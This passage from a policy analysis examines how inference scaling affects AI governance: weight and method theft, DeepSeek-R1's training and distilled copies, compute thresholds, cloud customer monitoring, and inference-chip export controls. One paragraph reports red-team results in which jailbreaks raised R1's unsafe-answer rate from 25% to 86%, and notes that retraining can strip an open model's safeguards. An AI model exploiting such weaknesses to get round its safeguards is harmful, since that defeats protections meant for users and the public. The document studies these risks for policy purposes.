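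But a state could use a stolen model selectively. An intelligence service could run it on a thousand important hacking operations, the case in the last row of the table, and is far better than a criminal group at stealing the weights. A state could also use the stolen model to generate training data for its own model. With 100,000 chips, it could produce a million very long answers in days. Kidd's comparison of total chips is of little help in assessing either use.

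### Stealing the method instead

If part of a model's ability comes from how it uses inference, a thief might want the developer's method for teaching it to do that more than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work on weights to methods of this kind. It contrasts a stolen weight file, which gives a thief "immediate, deployable capability", with a stolen method, which can improve every model the thief builds afterwards.

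A thief who steals a training method still needs enough compute to use it. Better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, according to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. Stealing a year's progress would therefore let a thief match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with a training run of about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A state might manage a run that size, but a terrorist group could not. The group could still sell the method to someone with enough compute.

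Small teams could use cheap methods applied after pre-training, including some of the techniques behind reasoning models, to strengthen models that anyone can download. Inference scaling has therefore moved some of the value from the weights to know-how, which is harder to protect. Twenty experts who contributed to a 2025 workshop thought attackers at every level of skill could exploit people and careless processes, and participants warned that a major advance could leak through an overheard phone call. Outsiders can also copy some ideas by watching how a product behaves, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models as an example.

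Securing weights protects less than it appears to. In the ChinaTalk interview, Miller asked whether anyone can copy algorithmic advances or whether they depend on knowledge people gain by doing the work. Heim thought such unwritten knowledge mattered greatly in chip manufacturing and perhaps less in AI, because the field is young. He also expected researchers to find new ideas more easily in inference scaling than in pre-training, which they had already worked on for years.

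### Known thefts and new defences

Few thefts or leaks of model weights have been confirmed. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked. It cited news reports that Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023 and that the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both leaks happened before o1, so neither shows what thieves do with a model that needs heavy inference.

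The public record had changed little by autumn 2026. Alper reported for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases of stolen weights were known, although OpenAI and Anthropic had described many cases of Chinese companies training models on their outputs. The small number of known thefts is weak evidence that few took place. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew about had never become public, and such attackers often go undetected for years.

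Thefts might be rare for other reasons. Companies may have defended themselves well, or buying a model's answers may have been an easier way to copy what it could do. The chips needed to run a stolen model may also have deterred thieves, as Ord's argument implies, but there is no direct evidence for this.

Developers' defences are hard to judge from outside. In 2024 RAND urged leading companies to take several steps urgently, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, letting fewer people reach them and hiring outside teams to attack their defences. It thought companies could take most of these steps within about a year, but said they had not yet fully done so. By 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had the impression, without an audit, that most leading developers might already have the basic protections for their methods, which build on protections for weights.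 They expected the highest levels of protection to disrupt researchers' daily work and perhaps to need government help, for instance with vetting staff.

Biden's executive order, since revoked, had required companies to report how they protected the weights of very large models. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) seeking similar information. He asked about their defences and every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their weights. Alper reported that the companies did not immediately comment. The request suggests that even a senior member of Congress had no full account.

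Khanna warned in the letters that China could wipe out America's lead in AI by stealing the weights of an advanced model, and that theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity. Ord's argument weakens the first warning, because China would still need chips to run the stolen model across its economy, but it weakens the second much less.

Congress paid more attention to copying through outputs. In November 2026 a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. It recommended sharing threat information, strengthening defences and penalising illicit extraction. Guarding the weight file does not prevent this kind of copying, which does not require access to the file.

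### Which thieves gained

Hackers with a limited list of targets gained the most from inference scaling. They can pay for long answers on the tasks that matter, they can check automatically whether an attack has worked, and nobody can close their account. This is a fairly confident judgement about what stolen weights could do, based on how models perform with large inference budgets and not on any known theft. Terrorists seeking a biological weapon probably gained less, because longer answers may not supply knowledge that the model lacks.

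Stolen weights became less valuable to companies and chip-poor states that hoped to offer a model to millions of people. Answering that many users now takes so much compute that avoiding the cost of training hardly matters.

From roughly o1's release until mid-2025, while inference-at-deployment supplied most of the progress, states with many chips also lost some of the economic benefit of stolen weights. They have probably regained some of it since Grok 4, as developers put more inference into training, though outsiders cannot tell how much. The espionage value never fell for these states, and RAND thought nobody could yet keep them out.

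## DeepSeek-R1 and the spread of reasoning models

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 under a licence that lets anyone download, run and change it. R1 did about as well as o1 in mathematics. Ball, Kidd and Ord all made forecasts that can be checked against R1 and its successors.

| Who and when | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Ball, in *An Extraordinary Alien*, September 2024 | A Chinese company would produce a model similar to o1 "within a few months", and people might run models like o1-mini on their own machines in 6–12 months |
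| Kidd, January 2025, shortly before R1 | Fewer groups would be able to run a reasoning model at full strength than an equally capable model built by pre-training |
| Ord, February 2025, after R1 | Open-weight models would matter less, as products and as dangers, if their users had to pay for vast amounts of inference |

Ord knew about R1 when he made his forecast, and he named it alongside o1 as a model that uses its extra inference at deployment. The main test of his forecast is therefore what open-weight models did later.

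### How DeepSeek made it

DeepSeek started from the base version of V3, a language model it had released a month earlier. V3 is a "mixture of experts" model with 671 billion parameters, but each token passes through only about 37 billion of them, so it takes much less compute to train and run than its size suggests. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning to questions in mathematics, programming and logic, where a computer can check the answer. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A simple program gave points for a correct final answer and for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer. DeepSeek scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

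advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. DeepSeek adjusts the weights to make the right attempts more likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model has no difference to learn from, so it needs questions it gets right sometimes but not always.

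DeepSeek gave the resulting model, R1-Zero, no worked examples to imitate before reinforcement learning, although V3's pre-training data had contained a lot of written-out reasoning. Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer throughout, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times more common. Late in the run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and both the length of answers and the score jumped.

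R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on thousands of readable examples, after which it scored 59% on the AIME, well above the base model but below R1-Zero. DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning again, with a reward for staying in one language. Next, it trained the model on about 800,000 example answers, most of them correct solutions that an earlier version had written, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. The final model scored 79.8% on the AIME.

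The method worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more, but not on the smaller ones DeepSeek tried first. Those models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, gained little on the AIME and began repeating themselves as their answers got longer. This gives some support to compute thresholds, because DeepSeek needed a strong base model for reinforcement learning to work.

### Under every legal line

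V3's pre-training compute is easy to estimate with the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, counting only the parameters that work on each token:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from its own formulas, and Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* supports a figure of 3 × 10²⁴. For R1 itself, Caparelli Piochi gives 3.5 × 10²⁴, about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American thresholds.

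Some people doubted the V3 figure because Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice the compute and performed much worse. Epoch AI attributes the difference to V3's better design. So inference scaling was only part of the reason a model under the threshold could rival o1. The other part was ordinary progress in algorithms, which would have eroded a fixed threshold anyway.

Training R1 took little computation beyond what DeepSeek had already used for V3. DeepSeek reports that turning V3's base model into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, including the R1-Zero run. V3 took 2.788 million, so R1 added about 5%. In another analysis, Epoch AI assumes that an H800 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that reinforcement learning uses 5–20% of it. On those assumptions, R1's additional training took between 3 × 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, or 1–3% of V3's total.

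This is a problem for the proposed fixes to compute thresholds. V3's base model was public, so another company could have downloaded it and done the same reinforcement learning. The compute used would have fallen far short of the European Commission's one-third test for modified models and the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed. It might not even have exceeded MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which was drafted for a treaty to stop superintelligence.

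### R1 beside o1

DeepSeek tested R1 itself and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because it had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 (December 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2025, problems solved out of 15 | 3.3 | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
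| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The AIME 2025 row is the best evidence that R1 had not simply memorised the answers, because those problems came out after its training. Caparelli Piochi wrote that R1 matched o1's reported performance, which is fair for mathematics and programming contests. R1 was well behind o1 in recalling facts, as one would expect if reinforcement learning teaches a model to use what it knows but adds little knowledge.

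So Ball was right about the Chinese model. R1 came four months after OpenAI announced o1 and, as a set of online notes called *DeepSeek R1* points out, only a month after the version of o1 in the table. By then OpenAI had already demonstrated o3, its best model, so DeepSeek had caught up only with the previous one.

Ball's reasoning that researchers elsewhere would work out OpenAI's method also held up. In a statement quoted in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek on "an o1-level reasoning model" and said it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. In the ChinaTalk interview, Lennart Heim had made a similar but vaguer forecast that DeepSeek and academics would find new ways of using inference within a year.

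### What the price tag left out

DeepSeek put R1's training cost at $294,000, of which $202,000 was for R1-Zero, $82,000 for R1 and $10,000 for producing the training examples. This assumes a rental price of $2 an hour per chip and excludes the base model, V3. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives $5.576 million for V3 at the same rental price, so the two together come to about $5.9 million.

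That total still covers only the runs that produced the released models. The V3 figure explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The R1 figure omits trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, and neither figure includes salaries. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* cites an analysis by Nathan Lambert that put V3's true cost much higher. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found the same pattern at two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

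Even if DeepSeek actually spent ten times the reported amount, the total would be about $59 million, still below the $100 million in training costs that California's vetoed SB 1047 required before it covered a model.

The low figure understates what DeepSeek spent to develop R1. It is much closer to what a follower would spend, because DeepSeek published its training recipe and several of its failed experiments. A follower can skip most of the research and pay for the final runs. Anyone satisfied with R1 as it is can skip the training too.

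### What it took to run R1

R1 needs all 671 billion of its parameters in memory, even though it uses only 37 billion for each token. At one byte per parameter, that is 671 gigabytes. An H800 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so R1 needs at least nine of them, which in practice means two standard eight-chip servers. At DeepSeek's rental price, the two servers cost $32 an hour, or about $23,000 for a month of continuous use. A home computer could not hold the full model, but a university department or a small company could afford to rent the servers.

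Each answer was long. On 2024 competition problems R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average, and more than 18,000 on the hardest, while GPT-4o wrote 711. But R1 does little work per token. In the units of Ord's cost formula, parameters times tokens, an average R1 answer takes

(3.7 × 10¹⁰) × 8,793 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴

Ord had used a figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP for an ordinary thousand-token answer from a GPT-4-class model. R1's long answer took a third of that. Ord's figure assumed that every parameter is used for every token, so it was probably too high for any model built like V3. The online notes described R1 as 95% cheaper than o1, which also suggested that it needed less compute.

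Kidd's forecast compared a reasoning model with an equally capable one built by pre-training alone. That second model was never built, but Ord's old rule of thumb allows a rough guess at its running cost. R1 used about 12 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, equivalent under that rule to about 6 times as much pre-training compute. A model trained with 6 times the compute would normally have about 2.4 times as many parameters, so each of its answers would cost about 2.4 times as much as an ordinary model's. R1's answers cost 12 times as much, which made it about five times as expensive to run as the equally capable pre-trained model would have been.

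Kidd was right about the direction of the effect but greatly overestimated its size. He based his forecast on a thousandfold increase, which would have kept most groups out, whereas a fivefold increase on a cheap model keeps out almost no one. His forecast was more accurate for the strongest models at the time, since few people could afford o3 at thousands of dollars a puzzle. But R1 could already do things that had been new and expensive in September.

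Anyone who runs R1 on their own servers runs it without the company's protections. When DeepSeek's testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's rules, R1's share of unsafe answers rose from 25% to 86%. With DeepSeek's separate risk-control system switched on, the share under jailbreaks was 4%. V3 reached only 36% without that system, so the reasoning model was easier to misuse. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) add that further training by others could remove the protections built into a public model.

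### The small copies

DeepSeek released six smaller models with R1. It made them by training open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 example answers, with no reinforcement learning.

| Model | Memory at one byte per parameter | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 copy, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.5 GB | 28.9% | 33.8% | 954 |
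| R1 copy, 7 billion | 7 GB | 55.5% | 49.1% | 1189 |
| R1 copy, 32 billion | 32 GB | 72.6% | 62.1% | 1691 |
| R1 | 671 GB | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2029 |
| o1-mini | not published | 63.6% | 60.0% | 1820 |
| GPT-4o | not published | 9.3% | 49.9% | 759 |

The 32-billion-parameter copy beat o1-mini in mathematics and science but did worse in programming contests. Stored at half a byte per parameter, which usually reduces accuracy slightly, it takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer. Ball had thought people might run models like o1-mini locally within 6–12 months, but it took only four.

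Copying R1 also took less compute than training a reasoning model without it. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model scored 47% on the AIME, against 72.6% for the one trained on R1's answers. The 800,000 examples average about 5,400 tokens, or 4.3 billion in total. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them three times takes about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 13 of Nvidia's older A100 chips could do in a week at full speed. The European Commission's strictest limit for modifying someone else's model, which applies when nobody can estimate the original training compute, is about 13 times higher.

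These copies weaken the claim that inference costs limit spread, because they need less memory than R1. The 32-billion-parameter copy does nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1, and its answers are also long, but it fits on a machine that its user already owns. The user doesn't have to rent servers, and no cloud company sees what the model is doing.

The copies lost the most ability on tasks that required knowledge. The smallest one more than tripled GPT-4o's AIME score but scored only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing gets 25%. The small copies were good private assistants for programming or mathematics, but someone who needed expert knowledge of biology would have found them much less useful than R1, which itself trailed o1 on factual questions.

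### Copying from American models

Because R1's reasoning is public, any developer can train on it. American companies were more guarded, and OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, but a rival could still buy answers. A dataset the size of DeepSeek's, 4.3 billion tokens, would cost under $10,000 at $2 per million tokens, or about $345,000 at o3-pro's price of $80 per million. Either sum is small compared with the cost of training a base model.

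DeepSeek acknowledges in its paper that V3's pre-training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have picked up some of their abilities indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such data in the last phase of pre-training.

DeepSeek also applied its reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed and so before anyone could have copied o1's reasoning. The trained model solved 22% of the 2024 AIME problems, against about 8% for a version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. This shows that the method can work without copying, but 22% is far below R1's 80%. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, an outside researcher, Tunstall, said he could not be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to replicate R1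 suggested DeepSeek's recipe did not need OpenAI's examples. Together with Chen's statement that DeepSeek had found the ideas independently, the evidence favours DeepSeek on this point.

By 2026 the dispute had spread well beyond R1. OpenAI, Anthropic and November's congressional report had all accused Chinese developers of copying in this way. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot check most of the accusations.

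In a single year, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A company that far behind has a plausible motive to buy a rival's answers. It also has good reason to use its own chips more efficiently, which is how Epoch AI thinks such companies can stay close. Companies may be doing both, and nobody outside them knows the proportions.

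How much followers rely on copying rather than their own work affects how fast abilities spread. If followers depend on copying, developers can slow them by closing accounts, and followers will struggle to overtake the developers they copy. DeepSeek concluded that further progress may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. If followers can do both on their own, closing accounts only delays them.

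### Did open-weight models matter less?

R1 did not meet the condition in Ord's forecast, because its answers were long but cheap, though later models might. Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one four months later, as R1 did after o1's announcement, and the cost of a given ability falls tenfold a year, which was Kidd's figure. An ability that costs $4,560 per puzzle, like o3's at its highest setting, would still cost about $2,100 after four months, or $1,200 after seven. People could download the weights for free but not afford to use them much. Ord's argument would then hold for a time, especially for the newest and most expensive abilities.

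Inference costs are a much weaker barrier to an attacker with a short list of targets. In AISI's tests, the best models completed hacking tasks of about 14 hours with 50 million tokens. An open-weight model with R1's design would need roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to generate that many tokens, which would take one A100 a few hours at full speed. Real costs would be several times higher, because chips run below full speed and agents keep rereading their earlier work, but a single criminal could afford them. In January 2025, R1 was not good enough to do such tasks and could not even use tools. Once an open-weight model is good enough, inference costs will not stop this kind of attacker.

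As of late 2026, there is little evidence that open-weight models have become less important. By Moonshot's own account, its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models but matches them in some categories, roughly as R1 did with o1, and it faces much stronger competition than R1 did.

Ord's forecast was therefore wrong for the models people actually downloaded, at least about their danger. It was partly right about the economics, because free weights, like stolen ones, save a company that serves millions of people relatively little, but save a small group with a few hard tasks nearly all of its costs.

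## Whether the computing power used to run models can be monitored

Once a company has published a reasoning model's weights, no government can recall them, but anyone who runs the model still needs chips. A regulator that could monitor those chips might identify heavy users even if it could not control the model.

The argument that governments can monitor chips is older than o1. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasted chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which are files that people can copy and share without losing them. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to supply them, and it is easy to count them and the operations they perform. A few firms dominate the key steps in making them. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide, because they sit in big data centres that draw a lot of power.

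The paper applies this last point to deployment as well as training, but only at large scale. It recommends excluding small-scale compute from any controls, partly to protect privacy. That exemption matters more now that a small amount of compute, concentrated on a few questions, can make a model's answers much better.

### How cloud companies would check their customers

Many AI developers rent their chips, so a cloud company already knows who is using a lot of them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed borrowing a rule from banking, where a bank must establish who its customers are before it handles their money. The scheme would work roughly like this:

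1. The cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, and converts them into FLOP.
2. A customer approaching a set threshold provides its incorporation papers and the names of its directors and beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it.
3. The cloud company checks these details against government registers and lists of restricted organisations.
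4. The customer explains in outline what it wants the chips for and whether it will sublet them.
5. The cloud company watches for use that doesn't fit the explanation, such as signs of training from a customer that said it would only deploy a model.
6. The cloud company reports high-risk customers to the government and turns away any that the law bars.

Two months later the same researchers sent the US Commerce Department more detail in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023). The paper supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of it, and cutting off any customer that reached it without passing the checks. Reaching the threshold in 60 days would take about 48,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost at least $350 million in rent. Fewer than a dozen developers trained models on that scale, so the scheme would cost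 far less than its banking equivalent, which covers every customer and cost financial firms in the United States and Canada an estimated $56.7 billion in 2022.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies, besides keeping records, should protect models from theft, verify what customers report and enforce the rules by refusing service. Airlines have a similar role when they keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding. The proposal also covers companies that run their own data centres, because otherwise a developer could avoid the rules by calling its use internal, although these companies would be reporting on themselves.

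All of this was designed mainly for training. Egan and Heim set inference aside in their first paper, although their submission to the Commerce Department claimed that the scheme would also monitor large-scale deployment.

The claim holds for a popular service. By Ord's rough figures, a GPT-4-class model uses about 10¹⁷ FLOP to produce a 100,000-token answer, so a company renting chips to serve it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP after a billion answers. A cloud company would almost certainly notice a customer that size.

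A customer with a few hard questions would fall far below the threshold. A thousand answers of ten million tokens each take about 10²² FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the threshold. On Heim and Egan's assumptions, that means renting two ordinary eight-chip servers for 18 days, for about $35,000. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch this customer would also catch university laboratories and start-ups, and the scheme would then cover too many customers to keep its burden low.

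### Busy chips and what they compute

A cloud company can know how many chips a customer is using without knowing what the customer is doing with them. From billing records, it can calculate the most FLOP the customer could have used. Any single project will have used fewer, because chips run below full speed and the customer may divide them among several projects.

Distinguishing training from inference takes a little more information, which Heim and Egan thought cloud companies could get without seeing any code or data. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips exchange updates at regular intervals and send little data outside their cluster. A public chatbot runs as many separate copies, each on a small group of chips. It sends a steady stream of answers to many internet addresses, with less traffic at night. Heim and colleagues concluded that cloud companies could probably identify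 the type of work and the amount of compute it used.

Heim and Egan drew up their list of signals in 2023 to detect training runs, and they called it early research. Reasoning models have probably made the distinction between training and inference less useful. Inference done during training serves no outside customers, so it has no reason to slow down at night. Running a model on a single proof for a week would look much the same. Even if a regulator correctly identified a workload as inference, it would not know whether the customer was serving the public, improving a model or working on something dangerous.

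The content of the work is even harder to see. Heim and colleagues wrote that a cloud company could not check what kind of data a customer had trained on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Egan and Heim wrote that the purposes customers state in step 4 are also difficult to verify. Some cloud companies sell "confidential computing", which is designed to prevent the cloud company itself from seeing a customer's data.

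A company that serves a model sees much more than a company that rents out chips. When someone uses a closed model through its developer's API, the developer counts every token and can read the question. Ansari, who reviewed the main providers' documentation in May 2026, found that Anthropic and OpenAI already report how many tokens a model spent on reasoning, separately from the visible answer. An auditor could use those counts to check an inference-budget declaration. OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google kept its standard logs for 90, though OpenAI let some customers opt out of having their content stored.

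### Privacy

Dean Ball warned in 2024 that policing inference would mean monitoring all use of language models. The strength of this objection depends on what the government wants to know. Customers are already billed for chip-hours, so Egan and Heim argued that their scheme required no sacrifice of privacy. That is a fair argument for a scheme that measures only how much computing power customers use.

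But finding a user who asks only a few dangerous questions requires reading the questions. Ansari thinks the law would treat monitoring of individual queries more like communications surveillance than financial reporting, and that it is unsettled whether European or American privacy law allows monitoring detailed enough to be effective. Egan and Heim had expected an industry backlash against intrusive checks, citing the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI.

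Ball was therefore right about the kind of inference that most threatens training-compute thresholds. But what he described already partly exists, because companies that serve closed models keep logs and look for abuse. How much of that information a government may demand is unsettled. Sastry and colleagues worried that compute controls could expose commercial secrets and concentrate power, so they wanted procedural safeguards on every control.

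### Inference spread over many sites

Ord expected tracking the largest data centres to be less effective for inference than for training. During training, chips constantly exchange results, which works best when they are close together. Copies of a finished model that answer different people don't need to communicate, so a company that scales up inference a hundredfold needs many more chips but can put them wherever it finds space and electricity. Ord also expected customer checks to be less effective, since many more companies can supply the chips.

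Heim and Egan cited an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which they considered enough power for a large training run. Only a minority held AI chips, and nobody knew exactly how many. Inspectors could conceivably visit all of these data centres, but not every place that might house the two servers needed to run DeepSeek-R1.

A cloud company whose chips are spread over thirty data centres can still total a customer's use across all of them. Ord's argument is therefore a stronger objection to monitoring buildings than to monitoring customer records, at least while customers stay with one supplier.

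When a customer buys computing power from several suppliers, none of them sees the total. Banks have faced a similar problem. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. Some customers split their deposits to avoid being reported, which Congress later made a crime. For more than a decade after the law requiring these reports took effect, regulators did not enforce it and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply in 1985, when the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000.

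Heim and Egan suggested that cloud companies could compare customers using a cryptographic method that reveals only whether a customer close to the threshold is also buying a lot of compute elsewhere. American competition law might restrict such exchanges. Heim and Egan also wanted the government to collect regional totals every six months, so it would notice a surge in smaller purchases.

Ansari describes a harder case, networks that divide a single request among machines that have different owners and may be in different countries. Even an ordinary query can come from one country, go to a company based in a second and run in a third, on chips designed by a firm from a fourth, so each government controls one part of the chain. Yet Ansari points out that many countries have few of the chips used for training and can only hope to influence how companies deploy AI, so for them inference may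 be the only stage worth trying to monitor.

### Twenty ways to monitor and control inference

In September 2026 Ansari sorted the available methods into twenty mechanisms. Six monitor what a system is doing, seven verify that the monitoring is truthful, and seven restrict what the system or its users can do. Ansari rated each one's readiness on a four-point scale.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms | Examples |
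|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 | Counting tokens per request, identifying account holders, limiting how fast a customer can send requests |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or scaling up | 2 | Proving which model is running inside a sealed part of a chip |
| Requires R&D | Important parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 | A mathematical proof that a stated model produced a given answer |
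| Speculative | The idea exists only on paper | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

The top rating, which fifteen of the twenty items received, means that a provider has the basic technology in use, usually for billing or preventing abuse. It doesn't measure whether a regulator could rely on that technology. One of the fifteen is reporting the results of capability tests. Providers can do this today, but an outsider still has to take the developer's word that the tests happened as described.

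Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second rater independently checked seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. They agreed on five. The second rater gave the next lower rating to the other two, cryptographic signing of an AI agent's actions and monitoring of a model's written reasoning. If the second rater was right, the number of deployable mechanisms falls to thirteen. A statistical measure of their agreement was 0.74, which is usually described as substantial. A version that counts every disagreement equally gave 0.53. Seven mechanisms are too few to put much weight on either figure.

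### Proving which model is running

The near-term example in the table is called attestation. A regulator may know that a developer tested a model, but not that the model now answering customers is the same one. Attestation would settle this without anyone reading the customers' questions:

1. The operator loads the model into a sealed area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, which the rest of the machine cannot read or alter.
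2. The hardware calculates a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone changes the software or the weights.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
4. The regulator checks that the signature came from a genuine chip, then compares the fingerprint with that of the model the developer tested.

If the developer had trained the model further after its tests, the fingerprints would not match. The method alone does not reveal how long the model reasons, because the weights are the same whether the model writes a thousand tokens or ten million. To check an inference budget, the regulator would also need a trustworthy token count, perhaps from software running inside the same sealed area.

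Nvidia's H100 chips support this kind of protection, and Google rents out machines that use it. None of the four providers Ansari examined included it with answers from their ordinary model interfaces. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, since the technology exists, and thinks providers could comply within two or three years if the law required it.

The sealed area lets an operator prove what it is running, but it can also work against regulators by stopping the cloud company from seeing what a customer is doing. Which of these happens depends on whether the law requires the customer to supply the proof.

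### Operators who do not cooperate

Ansari also rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of opponent, defined by three levels of resources and four roles (developing, deploying, using or modifying a model). Ansari judged thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, six against a better-resourced user and three against a user with the resources of a state.

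Ansari rated seventeen of the twenty mechanisms inadequate against a state that deploys a model itself, and gave the other three partial credit: attestation, cryptographic signing and rate limits. The second rater checked only the readiness scores, so these ratings are one person's judgement. The result is still hard to dispute, because nearly all the mechanisms are features of a commercial platform, which a state can avoid by running a model in its own data centres. Even attestation depends on trusting the organisations that vouch for the chips' keys, which a capable state might compromise.

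States could agree to let each other monitor the computing power they use to run models. Ansari considers attestation one of the main tools for such an agreement, because several countries could set up a shared body to recognise the signatures. Attestation would cover only the data centres a state chose to include, so the other parties would still need a way to find undeclared chips.

Private users of open-weight models can avoid the platforms too. Someone who runs the 32-billion-parameter version of R1 on a gaming computer has no account or log with a provider. Ansari would use controls on the chips themselves in such cases, but Sastry and colleagues wanted to keep small-scale compute out of governance, which would exclude a single gaming computer. If the same person rents servers, the cloud company at least has the customer's name and billing records, which might help investigators after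 an attack but would probably not alert anyone beforehand.

Large commercial deployments are about as visible as large training runs, and the provider of a closed model can see more of its use than any cloud company can see of training. Monitoring is weakest for small groups running open models and for states with their own data centres. Small groups need so few chips that withholding them is hardly practical. But a state that wants to run models for millions of people needs a great many, which is why governments also try to control chip sales.

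## Export controls on chips suited to inference

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The early rules mainly targeted training and limited chips according to how much arithmetic they do per second and how fast they exchange data with each other. Because inference makes different demands on a chip, Nvidia could design the H20, which met the rules and still ran some models faster than the banned H100.

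### Why inference depends on memory

For each token a model writes, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory, along with stored results for every earlier token. These stored results, called the key-value cache, save the chip from reprocessing the whole text each time. The cache grows with every token and becomes large when a reasoning model writes tens of thousands of them. In training, the chip processes all the tokens of a text at once, so it does much more arithmetic for each fetch.

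In *Ban the H20*, a guest essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Somala estimates that chips typically use about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating text, compared with 30–50% in training. The rest of the time, they are mostly waiting for data from memory. Memory capacity and bandwidth (how fast the chip can read from memory) therefore matter more for inference than arithmetic capacity does. The last two rows of the table apply Somala's figures to a hypothetical model with 70 GB of weights, all of which the chip reads for each token.

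| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.4 TB/s |
| Most tokens per second for one user | 57 | 49 |
| Memory left for caches | 26 GB | 10 GB |

By this simple calculation, the H20 is 18% faster than the H100 for a single user. Somala reports that the H20's peak rate is 20% higher, and that the wait between tokens is 25% shorter when the chip serves few users at once.

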